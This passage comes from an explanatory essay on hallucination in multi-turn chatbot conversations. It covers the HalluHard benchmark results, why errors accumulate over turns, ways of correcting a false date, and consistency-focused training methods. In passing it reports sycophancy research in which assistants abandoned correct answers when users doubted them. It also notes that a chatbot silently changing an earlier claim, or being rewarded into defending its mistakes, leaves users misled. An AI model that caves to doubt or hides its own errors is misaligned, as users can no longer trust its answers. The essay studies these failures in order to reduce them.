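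### HalluHard

Evidence of snowballing within one reply doesn't show what happens over a conversation. Some dialogue benchmarks, such as DiaHalu and FineDialFact, test whether a model can spot hallucinations in conversations that people have already annotated. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has models hold the conversations themselves. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

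Each prompt tells the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims. A judge model then splits each reply into claims, searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds, and reads the full text where it can, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge checks the whole reply for packages, imports and functions that don't exist.

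To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three domains with citations and checked five claims per reply. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models.

| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8% | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
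| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate of any configuration tested, at 30%. The benchmark measures whether a claim agrees with the source that the model cites, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts against the model. The average also combines shares of claims with shares of whole replies in programming, so 30% is not the share of the model's claims that were false. In a check of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

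Web search reduced invented sources more than invented content. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but 51.6% of the claims still went beyond what the source supported. Claude Opus 4.5 improved much more on this measure, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

Reasoning reduced hallucination in some models, but more reasoning didn't always reduce it further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Fan and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning give longer, more detailed answers, which create more opportunities for error.

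### Why later turns contained more errors

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, because models often repeated the same wrong citations. On research questions, 3.7% to 20.5% of a model's incorrect first-turn references reappeared later, which is direct evidence that consistency can spread an error.

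But repeated references can explain only part of the rise. Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 incorrect references (about 7%) were repeated. The count excludes false ideas that returned without their citations, so the true share of repeated errors may be higher. Reasoning didn't reliably reduce repetition. It lowered the share of repeated references from 20.5% to 12.5% in GPT-5.2 but raised it from 5.4% to 9.4% in GPT-5.

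The questions also changed from turn to turn. The model playing the user had instructions to ask specific follow-up questions, which may have led to more obscure details. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to guess about little-known artworks and papers but more often declined to answer when asked about ones that didn't exist. A third turn about an obscure point of law could therefore contain more errors even if the first two had none. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o ran out of reliable knowledge about a topic.

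The programming results support the same conclusion. Hallucination rates fell over the conversation, which the researchers attribute to the questions moving from building a whole program to fixing one function. This suggests that a rising rate could come from harder questions as well as from earlier errors. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could correct the errors in the first reply, keep the follow-up questions the same, and count how many later errors disappear.

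The models in these tests are about a year old, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 and the leading models on AA-Omniscience have improved since 2025. But AA-Omniscience consists of separate questions, so progress on it doesn't show whether hallucinations still become more common as a conversation goes on.

### Repeating, changing or correcting a false date

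For example, a chatbot might correctly introduce the Flash as a comic-book superhero in its first turn, then wrongly date his first appearance to November 1956 in its second. The user then says that her mother was born in October 1956 and asks whether the Flash first appeared in the same month. By then, a search has given the chatbot the right date. It could respond in three ways.

| Policy | Third reply | New false claims | Contradicts the second turn |
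|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | "No, he appeared a month later." | One | No |
| Change silently | "Yes, he first appeared in October 1956." | None | Yes |
| Correct openly | "Yes. It was October 1956, and the November date I gave you was wrong." | None | Yes |

Repeating the error keeps the conversation consistent but leads to a new false claim, much as GPT-4's wrong answer about a prime led to false factors. Silently changing the date gives the user the right one, but if she notices the conflict, she can't tell which date to believe, and if she doesn't, she may keep November in her notes. Only an open correction lets her know which statement to discard.

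An explicit correction also leaves the chatbot a better record to work from. After a silent change, the conversation contains two dates with nothing to show which is right, and the model takes in both when it writes its fourth turn. There is some evidence that explicit corrections help. In the system described in *Features as Rewards*, most of the fall in hallucination came from leaving corrections in the text as the model continued, though that experiment dealt with corrections within a piece of writing, not across turns.

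A simple contradiction detector would penalise the open correction as much as the silent change, because both conflict with the second turn. Developers who reward consistency would therefore need to treat an admitted mistake differently from an unexplained reversal, or the reward would favour repeating the false date.

Open correction can also introduce errors, because a chatbot may "correct" something that was true. Suppose that 20 of its 100 earlier statements are false. When it rechecks them, it recognises 87% of the false ones, as GPT-4 did, and always replaces them with the truth, but it also wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. It then repairs about 17 statements and spoils 8. If only 5 of the 100 statements are false, the same chatbot repairs about 4 and spoils 9 or 10. An accurate model therefore needs a very reliable check before it revises its earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues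 didn't test how often the models rejected true claims, so the 87% figure isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4 would have gained from rechecking everything.

A user's reaction is a poor check on a chatbot's earlier answers. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that assistants of the time often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them. A chatbot should change its position because it has better evidence, and a user's doubt alone usually doesn't provide any.

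### Training for longer conversations

Recent training methods reward consistency over a whole conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai and colleagues trained models to play a patient, a student and a chat partner. They rewarded the models using automatic measures of whether each line agreed with the assigned persona and with earlier lines, and whether the character's answers to questions stayed the same. They report that inconsistency fell by more than 55%.

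These measures test whether responses agree with the character, not whether they are factually correct. That makes sense for a simulated patient, whose symptoms are fictional. But rewarding a chatbot that gives medical information for agreeing with its earlier statements could teach it to defend its mistakes.

Other work trains models to converse better without rewarding consistency as such. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reply less well to a request late in a conversation than to the same request on its own. Each test conversation has up to eight user turns on related topics, and the last request makes sense without the others. A judge model, GPT-4.1, compares the two replies. If the conversation makes no difference, the reply from the conversation should win half the time. It won 47.6% of the comparisons for GPT-5.2 and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat.

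Graf and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on artificial conversations. They took an existing request, had GPT-4.1 write related requests or paraphrases of it, and placed these before it as earlier turns. Adding 10,000 such conversations in ordinary fine-tuning raised the win rate from 30.1% to 42.9%. In preference training, 20,000 conversations, some made by having a model talk to itself, raised it from 35.0% to 44.2%.

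Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 61.4% after fine-tuning but was 68.0% after preference training. Graf and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning depends more than preference training on the quality of the model that wrote the examples. MMLU can't show whether the models carried errors from one turn to the next, because its questions are separate. The main test can't show this either, because it was designed to be insensitive to factual knowledge and used another model's replies as the earlier turns, so the tested model never had to respond to its own mistakes.

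Zhang and colleagues proposed reducing those mistakes by training models on examples that contain a question, a wrong solution, an admission such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right solution. They had seen GPT-4 correct itself this way in a few cases and wanted models to do it more often. Ordinary training on such examples would make the wrong solution more probable along with the correction. Developers can avoid this by leaving the wrong solution out of the loss, so that it serves only as context and the model learns to write what follows it. The examples should also include correct solutions that the model keeps when a user questions them, or it may learn to apologise for right answers too.
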